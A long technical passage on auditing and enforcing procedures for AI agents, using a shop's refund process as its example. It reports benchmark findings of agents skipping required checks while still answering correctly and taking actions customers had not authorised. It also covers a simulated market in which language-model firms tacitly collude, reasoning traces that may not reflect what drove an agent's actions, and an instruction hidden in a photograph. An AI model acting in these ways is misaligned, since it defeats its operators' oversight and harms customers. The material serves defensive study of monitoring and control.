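2. The shop's agent verifies who is asking and checks the request against fixed constraints, immediately before the action would take effect.
3. The shop's agent signs a statement with the result of each check and the outcome, such as "executed", "denied", "timeout" or "escalated".
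4. Each side signs an acknowledgement of the other's statement.

The shop's statement has to identify each constraint so that a third party can tell which check produced which result. A procedure hash and a clause number would work well for this. The shop's agent may issue only one statement per request, so it can't use a single request to justify two payments. Refusals leave the same evidence as payments. If the shop turns the customer down and the customer's agent acknowledges this, the customer can't credibly claim later that the shop never replied. Acknowledging a statement confirms only that it arrived, so the customer's agent can still dispute it in a later record.

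Either agent can stop halfway. For example, the customer's agent might take the money and never acknowledge the payment. Cryptographers call this the fair exchange problem, and showed decades ago that two parties can't fully solve it without a third. Mih's remedy lets the waiting party register its statement in a public log, marked as timed out. This proves that an acknowledgement is missing, but not whether the other agent withheld it or the network lost it.

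If one agent can't sign, the other may proceed and mark the record as offering less assurance. Mih hasn't defined a message format yet, so nobody can test whether two implementations would work together.

### Recording what people decide

Under clause 6 of the refund procedure, a member of the refunds team must approve any amount above the limit. Such approvals often end up in a chat thread or a comment on a ticket. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way to record them. People and agents work in a shared workspace, where a coordinating service checks each message and adds the accepted ones to a log. A reviewer can approve an agent's draft, reject it, override it, abstain or escalate the case.

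An override record contains a hash of the draft, the exact changes, the result and the reviewer's reason. The reviewer can also mark whether the agent's underlying decision still stands. An auditor can then tell an employee who softened the wording of a €400 offer from one who replaced the offer with a repair.

One of the draft's examples is a refund. An employee, Alice, gives an agent a case about a damaged order. The agent asks her whether to refund or replace it, then writes a draft reply. Alice changes the reply's tone and the amount of a goodwill credit. Two colleagues vote to authorise the credit, and another agent issues it. The log has fifteen entries. Without the ones about Alice and the two colleagues, an auditor would see a draft and a different final amount with no explanation.

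CHAP's examples identify policies by labels such as "support.refunds.v4". The shop should use the procedure hash instead. A plain CHAP log also doesn't prevent tampering. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* explains that signatures and the hash chain come from optional add-ons.

CHAP also cannot detect when a person approves a payment without reading the case, a problem Shahid and colleagues place outside its scope. The times in the log might reveal this, for example if someone approved forty refunds in a minute.

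| | Verifiable agent conversations | AIVS | Bilateral attestation | CHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | One signer for the whole record | The log's keeper, optionally | Both organisations | Each participant, optionally |
| Tool inputs and results | Included and signed | Stored, but outside the hash | A hash of the request, plus the outcome | References to calls, with hashes where available |
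| Approvals by people | No defined field | No defined field | Escalation to a person | Approvals, changes and reasons |
| Governing procedure | No defined field | No defined field | A reference for each constraint | A policy label |
| Stage | Draft of February 2026 | Draft of March 2026 | Draft of July 2026, no message format | Draft of June 2026, two implementations |

CHAP is the furthest along, since its two implementations pass the same tests, but Shahid and colleagues say it still needs comparative studies. None of the four proposals has a defined place for everything the refund record should contain, so the shop would have to combine them or add its own fields. Either way, every part of the record should include the hash of the opening statement, so that an auditor can tell which entries belong to session R-7731.

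### The conformance check, step by step

A conformance check compares the record of a session with the procedure that governed it:

1. Find the opening statement, verify both signatures and read the procedure hash.
2. Fetch the document with that hash from any archive that has it.
3. Recompute the hash of the document. If it doesn't match, look for another copy. If no copy matches, stop and report "undecidable".
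4. Verify the signatures on the messages and look for gaps in the running numbers.
5. Begin in the procedure's starting state and take the recorded steps in order. Compare each step's sender, type, content and time with the rules for the current state.
6. Mark the step "permitted", "forbidden" or "not covered", and note the clause. If the evidence that a clause requires is missing, mark the step "undecidable".
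7. Move to the state that the step actually produced, even if it was forbidden. Money that an agent paid in breach of the rules has still left the account, and the auditor has to judge the later steps from there.
8. At the end, check whether the session finished in one of the ways the procedure allows.

In the refund example, suppose that the two texts differ only in their limit, that the shop has added a clause that keeps each session under its bound version until it ends, and that the record contains no approval by a person.

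| Time | Step | Under the €500 text | Under the €250 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:51 | Customer's agent requests €400 | Permitted (clause 2) | Permitted (clause 2) |
| 13:53 | Shop's agent asks for a photograph | Permitted (clause 3) | Permitted (clause 3) |
| 13:57 | Shop's agent offers €400 | Permitted (clauses 2 and 5) | Forbidden (clause 6) |
| 14:02 | Customer's agent accepts | Permitted (clause 2) | Permitted (clause 2) |
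| 14:05 | Shop's agent pays €400 | Permitted (clause 5) | Forbidden (clauses 5 and 6) |

The agents signed the €500 text, so the refund conformed. If they had signed the €250 text, the breach would have begun at 13:57, eight minutes before any money moved, because clause 6 requires approval before the agent makes the offer. The customer's agent broke no rule under either text.

A request marked "not covered" can still have a required response. If the customer's agent had asked for a voucher instead of money, the auditor would find nothing about vouchers in the procedure and mark the request "not covered". But clause 9 sends such requests to the refunds team, so the shop's agent would be forbidden to grant the voucher itself.

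An auditor needs evidence from outside the session to check some clauses. Earlier refunds for the same machine count towards the limit in clause 5, so a refund of €150 last month would bring the total to €550, over the limit even under the €500 text. Clause 7 gives the buyer 30 days from delivery, so the auditor also needs the delivery date. The verdicts in the table assume no earlier refunds and a recent delivery. Without the refund history and the delivery date, an auditor should mark the payment "undecidable".

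Ordinary code can check clauses about amounts, senders and deadlines. Other clauses require interpreting a message, for example to decide whether it was a question or an offer. A language model can help with these, but the audit report should show which verdicts came from a model so that a person can review them.

### A score that hides the missing approval

An operator with thousands of sessions may want a single score for how closely its agents follow the procedure. Process mining, a field that reconstructs business processes from event logs, already uses such scores. One of the best known is token replay, which Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst developed in the 2000s.

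Token replay treats the procedure as a chain of steps that pass along a token. Each step consumes the token left by the previous step and produces one for the next. The replay produces one token at the start and consumes one at the end. If a step occurs when its token isn't there, the replay supplies the token and counts it as missing. Tokens that nobody has used by the end count as remaining. The score is

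fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

where m is the number of missing tokens, c consumed, r remaining and p produced. A session that follows the procedure exactly scores 1.

Take a procedure with the steps request, check, approve, refund and notify, and a session in which nobody approved the refund:

| Event | Consumed | Produced | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | The replay produces a token for "request" |
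| Request | 1 | 1 | |
| Check | 1 | 1 | Its token waits for "approve" and is never used |
| Refund | 1 | 1 | No token from "approve", so one is missing |
| Notify | 1 | 1 | |
| End | 1 | 0 | The replay consumes the last token |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 1 missing, 1 remaining |

The fitness is therefore ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.8.

This score doesn't show that the missing step was the human approval. A session in which the shop approved the refund but forgot to notify the customer would also score 0.8. In a straight sequence of n steps, leaving out any one of them gives 1 − 1/n, so the same missing approval would score 0.98 in a procedure with fifty steps. Averaging across sessions makes the omission even harder to see. If ten sessions out of a thousand score 0.8 because they lack the approval and the rest are perfect, the fitness of the whole log is 0.998.

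Basic token replay also ignores amounts. Both of the shop's texts allow the agent to pay either directly or after an approval, depending on the sum. Because both texts have the same steps in the same order, the €400 refund would score a perfect 1 under each, including the one that forbids it.

Later process mining methods can check data as well as order, and can penalize skipping an important step more heavily. The shop could use them to make a missing approval count a hundred times as much as a missing notification, though someone still has to choose the weights. For a dispute about one refund, a list of the forbidden steps and the clauses that forbid them is more useful than any score. A score is better for choosing which of several thousand sessions a person should look at first.

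### What a conforming record leaves open

A record can pass the check and still contain false statements. Suppose the customer's agent wrote that the coffee machine's pump had failed. The agent's signature proves that it sent the message, but not that the pump was broken. The auditor can test that claim only against something outside the record, such as the returned machine. Likewise, the auditor should compare the shop's entry for the payment with a bank statement.

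Rerunning the model may not show what happened either, because its replies vary from run to run. They can vary even with random word choice turned off, since rounding on a shared server can depend on which other requests it is processing at the same time. The provider may also have withdrawn the model before anyone checks the session.

An auditor can still rerun the code around the model, feeding it the recorded responses instead of making new calls. This tests, for example, whether the shop's limit check would have stopped a payment of €600. Running the model a hundred times on the same complaint can show how often it offers €400, which helps in judging the agent in general but doesn't explain the offer at 13:57.

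The record may include the model's written reasoning. Birkholz and colleagues define an entry for it, but they warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from what produced its actions, and some providers supply it only in encrypted form. The auditor can check most clauses of the refund procedure without this reasoning, because they don't depend on why the agent acted. The reasons matter after a breach, when the shop wants to know whether its agent misread the limit or followed an instruction hidden in the customer's photograph.

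### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a session to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Finding these errors was hard even for experts. Three of them spent 84 hours in total on the logs, almost half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Language models did much worse, with best accuracies of 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

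The logs also recorded only what each agent wrote, not what it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the 184 failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They assembled 220 failures with complete records and measured how much a model's accuracy depended on each part of the record.

| What the model could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
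|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without the description of the system and task | 57% | 23% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence for recording inputs as well as outputs. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspicious step to test whether a correction would have helped raised its accuracy in identifying the step only from 30.3% to 33.3%. In these tests, the model knew the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, accuracy with complete records fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. Auditors of a disputed refund seldom know the correct answer, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

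The two studies also assign blame differently. Suppose one agent misreads a receipt, and a second agent, whose job is to check receipts, misses the mistake. Zhang and colleagues would blame the misreading, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame the second agent, because the task was still recoverable until it missed the mistake. An auditor has a basis for applying the second definition if the procedure assigns the duty to check receipts, but otherwise people could argue about whether any agent had that duty.

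Later work uses much larger collections, with mixed results. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after an error was inserted. This makes the cause known without 84 hours of expert work, but inserted errors may look different from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the answer. A simple classifier that reads one message at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on another collection, AFTraj, because it did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. This gives operators reason to be wary of high scores on inserted errors.

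Finding the step remains harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several newer methods on the original 184 failures, and all were markedly less accurate at identifying the step.

The fault can also lie in a document. In one test case from *TRACE* (2026), an agent's instruction file sets a limit of $50,000 for ordinary invoices, but the official policy sets it at $25,000. The agent puts a $45,000 invoice through the ordinary process instead of sending it to the procurement department. The agent followed its instructions, so the error came from the instruction file. If the file had included the hash of the policy it was based on, a simple program could have detected that the policy had since changed.

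These studies look for the causes of failed tasks rather than breaches of the procedure. The refund under the €500 text, for example, may have been a mistake that broke no rule. When a clause sets a number, checking conformance is also far more reliable than using a model to identify causes.

None of this research tests whether auditors do better with a fixed procedure. AgentRx comes close, since *CatchBench* (2026) describes it as diagnosing individual steps against constraints, with 170 annotated failures. Chen and colleagues' results also hint that a fixed procedure might help, because accuracy fell when the auditors weren't given a description of the system that included its design documents. But that description also included the task and the agents' prompts, and the auditors were language models looking for causes rather than people looking for breaches.

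Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by planting breaches in a few hundred refund sessions and giving every auditor the same logs. Half of the auditors would also get the text of the procedure that governed each session, and the other half would instead get the shop's current policy. The researchers could then compare how many breaches each group found, how many valid payments it wrongly flagged and how long it took.

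## Finding out whether agents follow the procedure, and enforcing it

The hash in the opening statement proves that the €500 text governed session R-7731, but not that either agent understood or obeyed it. An agent can misread a clause, follow a routine that departs from the document it came from, or break a rule it understands. The shop can check for misreadings and faulty routines before it uses a procedure with real money. Disobedience is harder to rule out in advance, so the shop also needs ways to enforce the rules.

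### Two readings of one text

Clause 7 of the refund procedure gives the buyer 30 days from delivery to send a request. Suppose a courier delivers a coffee machine at 15:00 on 1 March, and the buyer's agent sends a request at 16:00 on 31 March. Two agents can cite the same clause with the same hash and still disagree about whether the request is on time. An agent that counts 30 periods of 24 hours will find it an hour late, while one that counts calendar days, starting the day after delivery, will find it on time.

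Real procedures have similar gaps. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on standard operating procedures (SOPs), the written instructions businesses give staff for routine work. One example is a university health centre's procedure for registering patients. Steps 4 and 6 both tell staff to verify the patient's insurance, but the procedure doesn't explain how to do this or why to do it twice. An experienced receptionist would probably know, but one agent might run the same check twice while another skips step 6 as a duplicate.

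### Testing before use

The shop can settle many of these questions by publishing test cases with the text. Each one describes a situation and gives the correct response. For the €250 text, they could include:

| Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Request for €250.00, no earlier refunds | The agent may offer it without approval |
| Request for €250.01, no earlier refunds | The agent needs approval before it makes the offer |
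| Request for €150 on a machine with an earlier refund of €120 | The agent needs approval, because the total is €270 |
| Delivery at 15:00 on 1 March, request at 16:00 on 31 March | In time, because the shop counts calendar days from the day after delivery |
| Request for €100 on a replacement machine, after a €200 refund on the original | No approval needed, because a new serial number makes it a new item |
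| The payment system sends no confirmation | The agent checks whether the money has left before it tries again |

By writing such a list, the shop may also discover that its text has unwanted results, such as giving a replacement machine a fresh limit. Because the cases help define what the clauses mean, the shop should publish them under the same identifier as the text.

One run per case is enough to test a routine, which normally gives the same answer every time, but an agent that calls a language model needs many runs. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent runs, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on such cases is below about 1%. For a shop with 10,000 refunds a year, that still allows up to about 100 errors a year. The shop should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. In one of the setups Nandi and colleagues tried, Claude 4 Opus completed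 72.4% of the tasks and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 63.3%, though Sonnet is the cheaper line of models.

Test cases cover only situations that somebody thought of. To find others, the shop can feed thousands of generated requests to two independently written routines and look at where they differ, without knowing the right answers beforehand. Each difference points to a bug in one of the routines or an ambiguity in the text. The shop should also run trial sessions, without real money, between its agent and a customer's, because some faults appear only when the two interact, for example when each waits for the other to write first.

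Nagarajan and colleagues found an error this way while checking logs of customer-service agents against written policies. They had every rule programmed a second time, independently, from the frozen policy text. Both versions gave identical results for one collection of logs. For the other, the comparison revealed the error, which an auditor with only the original program would have had no reason to suspect. The original program matched tool calls with their results by an identification number that most logs used more than once, so it had paired some completed actions with unrelated results.

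Agreement between two routines is weaker evidence than disagreement. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two routines written by the same language model may well share even more errors, so it makes sense to have different models, or a model and a person, write them.

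A routine needs to be checked against its document as well as run, as a fault in SOP-Bench's own software shows. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports that SOP-Bench's procedure for inspecting warehouse packages relies on a tool that was supposed to compare each barcode with the correct value. Instead, the tool's code decided whether they matched based on whether the purchase-order number was odd or even. An agent that followed the procedure faithfully would get the wrong result in 41% of cases, and agents that bypassed the tool scored better.

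### How well agents follow written procedures

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since renamed SOPBench, states every rule twice, as prose for the agent and as code for the checker. For instance, an agent at a vehicle licensing office may book a driving test only for someone who is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. To pass a benchmark task, the agent must take no forbidden action, leave the database in the correct state and make all the required checks before acting. An agent that books a test for an eligible person without looking up their age therefore fails. The scores are out of date because the models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, but the method is still good.

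SOP-Bench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, contains more than 2,000 tasks from 12 business fields. It scores only the final answer, so an agent can pass without carrying out the procedure. To measure how often this happens, Schabert and Peters tested four models with downloadable weights in July and August 2026, giving them the full text of each procedure. They counted a correct answer as "grounded" only if the agent had called at least half of the tools the task required. By this measure, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 85.5% of tasks, GLM 5 in 84.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 78.6% and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B in 61.0%.

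Correct answers that weren't grounded made up only 2.1% to 4.5% of all runs, but they were concentrated in certain procedures. In a procedure for vetting business customers, they made up 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers. A bank could not show a regulator that it had vetted those customers, even though the verdicts were right.

Schabert and Peters raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 61% to 83% by rewriting the procedures more clearly. They used "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY" in their standard technical meanings, named the tool for each step, and spelled out thresholds and unusual cases. In early trials, adding the capitalised words alone had made hardly any difference. But the clearer text also made it easier to infer an answer without running the checks, and the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

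The most widely used tests of this kind belong to the tau-bench family, which the company Sierra started in 2024. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the basic design. An agent receives a policy document, talks to a simulated customer and acts through software tools, and the benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The pass^k measure is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task.

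According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the first attempt in the older airline, retail and telecom tests. A newer banking test is harder because the rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Even when Sierra gave an agent the relevant documents, success was only about 40%, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty. Many models took the right actions and then others the customer hadn't authorised, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

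GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4% of its attempts at the banking tasks, and in all four attempts on 20.6% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded four times in a row on only about 2% of them. The model must therefore handle some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. An operator can test which kinds of cases an agent handles reliably and send the rest to people.

Benchmarks can also have unclear rules. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits in which small ambiguities in tau-bench's policies changed whether a run counted as a success. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the older tests, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.

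*EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), a newer test of work in business systems from Artificial Analysis, also makes success depend on following policy, and its actions are irreversible. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5 leads with 51.1%, just ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%.

Scores fall much further when a benchmark also checks what the agent told the customer. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 tasks from regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one, a cash machine pays out $60 but debits $100, and the customer reports the error by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, under US rules it must tell the customer so and provide an address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without giving the customer this information.

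Seven models produced the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but only 13.8% of the runs also met the process requirements. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tied at 77.5% on outcomes alone, but scored 21.7% and 13.3% when process also counted. *BABA-Bench* found similar shifts among patients' advocates, where Kimi K3 fell from fourth place to a tie for seventh.

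Some of the gap in *CXBench* comes from strict marking. A run fails if it misses a single requirement, however minor, and 329 of the 466 runs with a good outcome and a bad process failed only the checks made by a language model acting as judge. Still, the judge doesn't seem to have been too harsh. It agreed with a human expert on 106 of 120 runs, and the published accuracy figures imply that it passed 33 of the 120 while the expert passed 27. But Yu and colleagues had used those runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. The newest large model they tested was GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the strongest.

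### Simulated markets with and without enforcement

These benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent follows rules when it has little to gain by breaking them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested agents that could profit from a breach. In their simulated market, language models run two firms that sell the same two products. In each round, a firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. Each model is instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The firms can't message each other, but they see up to 30 rounds of past prices and quantities and keep their own notes.

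Each firm can raise its profits by specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival, which gives each a near-monopoly. Earlier research had found that models divide markets this way without being told to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market became. They calculated concentration by summing the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 0.82 if one firm has 90%. They compared the results with those of firms that compete independently, then placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

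They compared three regimes:

1. The firms had no rules about competition.
2. Each prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output. It warned that somebody might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it.
3. A public rule document, or manifest, set out what counted as a warning sign and what would follow. An ordinary program watched for those signs using fixed thresholds. Another program imposed the prescribed penalty, which could be a warning, a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, or a temporary suspension from the market. Firms that returned to competing could regain good standing.

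The software issued the manifest before the firms made any decisions, and every entry in the enforcement log contained the manifest's SHA-256 hash. In each round, the agents received a short notice with both firms' status, any penalties and advice on how to recover, but not the manifest itself.

Three of the six model configurations paired a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three paired two different models. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

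| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Manifest with monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition in the prompt did not reliably improve results. It lowered the mean tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The manifest with sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. A test treating each configuration as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs.

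Even with the rules published, the software took action against firms in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. In those runs, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. The improvement therefore seems to depend heavily on actual penalties, not only on the threat of them.

The experiment can't separate the effect of fixing the rules from the effect of enforcing them. Both regimes with rules kept them stable, since the notice in the prompt was also a fixed text. They differed in what the rules contained, in the feedback that firms received each round, and in monitoring and penalties. No regime enforced rules that could change without notice, and none published the hashed manifest without enforcing it. The results are therefore good evidence that the combination works better than a bare prohibition, but no evidence that the hash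 or the fixed wording made the agents behave better. Researchers could test the effect of fixed rules by keeping the same penalties and letting the thresholds change unannounced in half of the runs.

The monitoring program also looked for specialisation and concentration, the same things that determined the collusion tier, and the notices advised firms to diversify. A firm could have learned to stay under the thresholds and restrict competition in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. The fall in profits suggests more competition, but the fines account for some of it.

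They had chosen the penalties in pilot runs, discarding versions that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the manifest by its hash before collecting new runs for the comparison, so they could not have adjusted the manifest to fit the final results. But the penalties may still work better in this market, which has only two firms and no communication between them, than in others.

Their argument for sanctions rests on a simple condition, which is that penalties deter a profit-seeking agent if

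p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that a breach leads to a penalty, S is the cost of the penalty and Δπ is the gain from the breach. Suppose a customer's agent could gain €150 by lying about the state of a coffee machine, and the shop catches one lie in ten. The penalty would have to cost at least €1,500, far more than the machine is worth. The condition also assumes an agent that weighs costs against gains. If the shop's agent pays €400 because it has misread the limit, the threat of a fine makes no difference.

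### Refusing forbidden steps

To prevent mistakes like that, the shop needs ordinary code that checks the agent's payments before they go through. A payment server can refuse any unapproved payment above the limit, regardless of why the agent attempted it. The server has to apply the limit in the version of the procedure that governs the session, which may not be the newest.

Schabert and Peters tested a stricter design, in which a server gives the agent one step of the procedure at a time and releases the next only after the agent reports a result. Agents called at least half of the necessary tools in 95–99% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 76–95% when the prompt contained the whole procedure. Correct answers reached without the required work fell to 0.2–0.3% of runs. Grounded accuracy rose from 61.0% to 67.5% for the small Ministral model, which had struggled to work out the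 procedure from a long text.

The design cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run. The three larger models also gave fewer correct answers, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, partly because they could no longer take shortcuts or look ahead. Being unable to look ahead lowered accuracy most in procedures with many branches. In one such procedure, for classifying videos, grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points across the four models.

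A server like this also can't verify that the agent has done everything a step requires. When Schabert and Peters counted only runs in which the agent had called every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse with steps released one at a time. Releasing steps this way also makes agents follow a badly ordered procedure more faithfully. One customer-service procedure put the test for escalating a case before the test for marking it as resolved, so agents escalated cases that were already resolved. In pilot runs, agents given this procedure step by step scored 14 points lower than agents given the full text, and reversing the two tests reduced the gap to 4 points.

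The server can refuse an action only if an agent attempts it. If the shop's agent never tells the customer about a right to a repair, there is no message to refuse. The shop can solve this by making the notice a condition of payment. The shop has less control over what the buyer's side does. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes telecom tasks in which the customer has to carry out some required actions that the agent can't. The shop's server can't make a buyer return a coffee machine, though it can hold back the money until the machine arrives. Even messages that the procedure permits can carry unintended signals, for example through their timing or the amounts they contain.

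### Approval before a step

Requiring approval lets someone judge things that code can't, but only if they see the right information. In *CXBench*'s standard setup, the agent prepares a draft, the simulated customer confirms the details, and separate software submits the draft only if it matches what the customer confirmed. When Yu and colleagues instead let GPT-5.4 submit drafts itself, the share of runs with both a correct outcome and a correct process fell from 20.8% to 0.8%.

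Most of this drop came from checks on the submission. Without those checks, the figure for direct submission was 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference from 20.8%. So the confirmation step enforced confirmation but did little to enforce the agent's other duties. A customer can tell whether the amount and merchant are right, but probably doesn't know that the bank also owes them a notice about written confirmation.

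The person who approves a refund at the shop can be in the same position. If the screen shows only "€400, coffee machine, pump failed", they can't tell whether the shop has already paid a refund on the same machine. The approval request should therefore include earlier refunds, the delivery date and the clause that requires approval.

### Sanctions afterwards

Some breaches become visible only over many sessions. A customer's agent may open one session after another until the shop accepts its story, without sending anything that the shop's server would refuse. An employee who sees one case at a time may not notice the pattern. Similarly, in the simulated market, a firm could produce any quantity within its capacity, and only the trend over several rounds suggested collusion. The shop can search its records for such patterns and respond by suspending the agent, requiring approval for all of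 its requests or reclaiming money from its operator.

By then the money has gone, and the shop may not get it back. Penalties can also hit the wrong party if the monitoring program mistakes ordinary behaviour for a breach. In the market experiment, the software rejected 244 suspension requests because the firm's suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. A shop could adopt a similar safeguard and issue a warning before suspending a customer's agent.

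The programs that refuse payments and impose penalties can depart from the written procedure as easily as any other program. For example, a payment server might apply the limit to each payment instead of each item. The shop should run the published test cases against its enforcement code as well as its agents, and record the version of that code with every refusal and penalty.

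## Changing a procedure that agents are using

At some point, the shop will find a fault in its refund procedure or decide on a different limit. It can publish a new text with its own hash in minutes, but it also has to decide what happens to sessions that are still open. In session R-7731, for example, the shop's agent had already offered €400 when the €250 text took effect at 14:00. The shop has three options:

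1. It can let the session finish under the version that the agents signed.
2. It can stop the session and open a new one under the new version.
3. It can migrate the session, which means moving it to the new version while keeping its history.

An auditor who later examines the €400 payment, which nobody at the shop approved, would reach a different verdict in each case:

| What the shop does at 14:00 | Text that governs the payment at 14:05 | Verdict |
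|---|---|---|
| Lets the session finish | The €500 text | Permitted |
| Stops it and starts again | The €250 text, in a new session | Forbidden |
| Migrates it | The €250 text, in the same session | Forbidden |

Sessions that finish under their original version are the easiest to audit, because one text covers every step. But the shop has to support the old version until the last of these sessions closes, and it keeps paying under a limit it no longer wants.

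A restart also leaves one text per session, but the customer's agent has to send its request again and loses the €400 offer. The shop may not have the right to restart. Clause 10 lists the ways a session can end, and a new version isn't one of them, so the shop would break the text it had signed. Migration avoids this lost work, but the auditor then has to apply two texts to one session and check whether the switch between them was valid.

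### When a session may migrate

Businesses had this problem long before AI agents, because an insurance claim, for instance, can stay open for longer than the rules for handling it stay the same. Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam (2004), in *Correctness Criteria for Dynamic Changes in Workflow Systems*, surveyed the ways in which researchers had proposed to change business processes while they run. A central criterion in this research is that a running case may migrate if its history so far could also have occurred under the new version. If h is the list of steps taken so far and P′ is the new procedure, the condition is

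h ∈ Pref(P′)

where Pref(P′) is the set of all beginnings of sessions that P′ allows. For R-7731, the answer depends on when the €250 text arrives:

| New text arrives at | Steps so far | May the session migrate? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | Request for €400, question about a photograph | Yes |
| 14:00 | Also an offer of €400 without approval | No |
| 14:03 | Also the customer's acceptance | No |
| 14:06 | Also the payment of €400 | No, and the session is over |

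The session can no longer migrate from 13:57, when the shop's agent makes an offer without the prior approval that clause 6 requires. If the clause required approval only before payment, the session could still migrate at 14:03, and a member of the refunds team would have to approve the €400 before the agent paid it. After the payment, the session could not migrate under either wording.

If the shop migrated the session at 14:00 anyway, its agent would no longer be allowed to pay the €400 it had promised. An auditor who applied the new text to the whole session would also wrongly report the offer as a breach, although the rules allowed it when the agent made it.

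The criterion tests whether a history is consistent with the new rules, but not whether the change is fair. It would let the shop move the session to the €250 text at 13:55, five minutes after signing the €500 text. The shop therefore also needs a right to change the terms, either from a clause in the signed text or from a new agreement, such as the explicit renegotiation in Feng's IETF draft.

Workflow researchers often relax the criterion for steps that repeat. They compare only the latest round of a loop with the new version, since otherwise an old round could block a harmless migration. Ignoring earlier rounds would be dangerous for refunds, because if a session includes several part-payments, the earlier ones still count towards the limit. The check has to include them.

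Some conflicts don't show up in the history. In *On Dealing With Semantically Conflicting Business Process Changes* (2003), Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam point out that a change to the general process can conflict with a change someone has already made to an individual case. Suppose the refunds team lets one buyer keep a broken machine, and the next version of the procedure requires buyers to return the machine before payment. Each change makes sense separately, but together they would leave the buyer waiting for money that the shop's agent may never pay. The shop should record such exceptions in a form that a program can find, and have a person review those sessions before they migrate.

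### Pinned and upgraded runs

Temporal, a company whose software keeps long-running programs going through crashes and restarts, offers operators a similar choice. According to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, an operator can mark a type of program as "pinned", so each run finishes on the version of the code it started with, or as "auto-upgrade", so runs move to new code as the operator releases it.

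Auto-upgrade has to pass a test similar to the migration criterion. Temporal restores a run by executing its code again from the beginning, but takes the results of completed steps from a stored history. If the new code produces a different step from the one in the history, the run stops with an error. In *Safe deployments with Temporal Worker Versioning on Kubernetes*, Jones (2026) describes hitting such errors repeatedly after moving some personal projects to Temporal. Going back to an older version can cause the same problem. A run gets stuck if the old code can't reproduce steps that the newer code took, according to the forum discussion *Worker versioning and workflow routing*.

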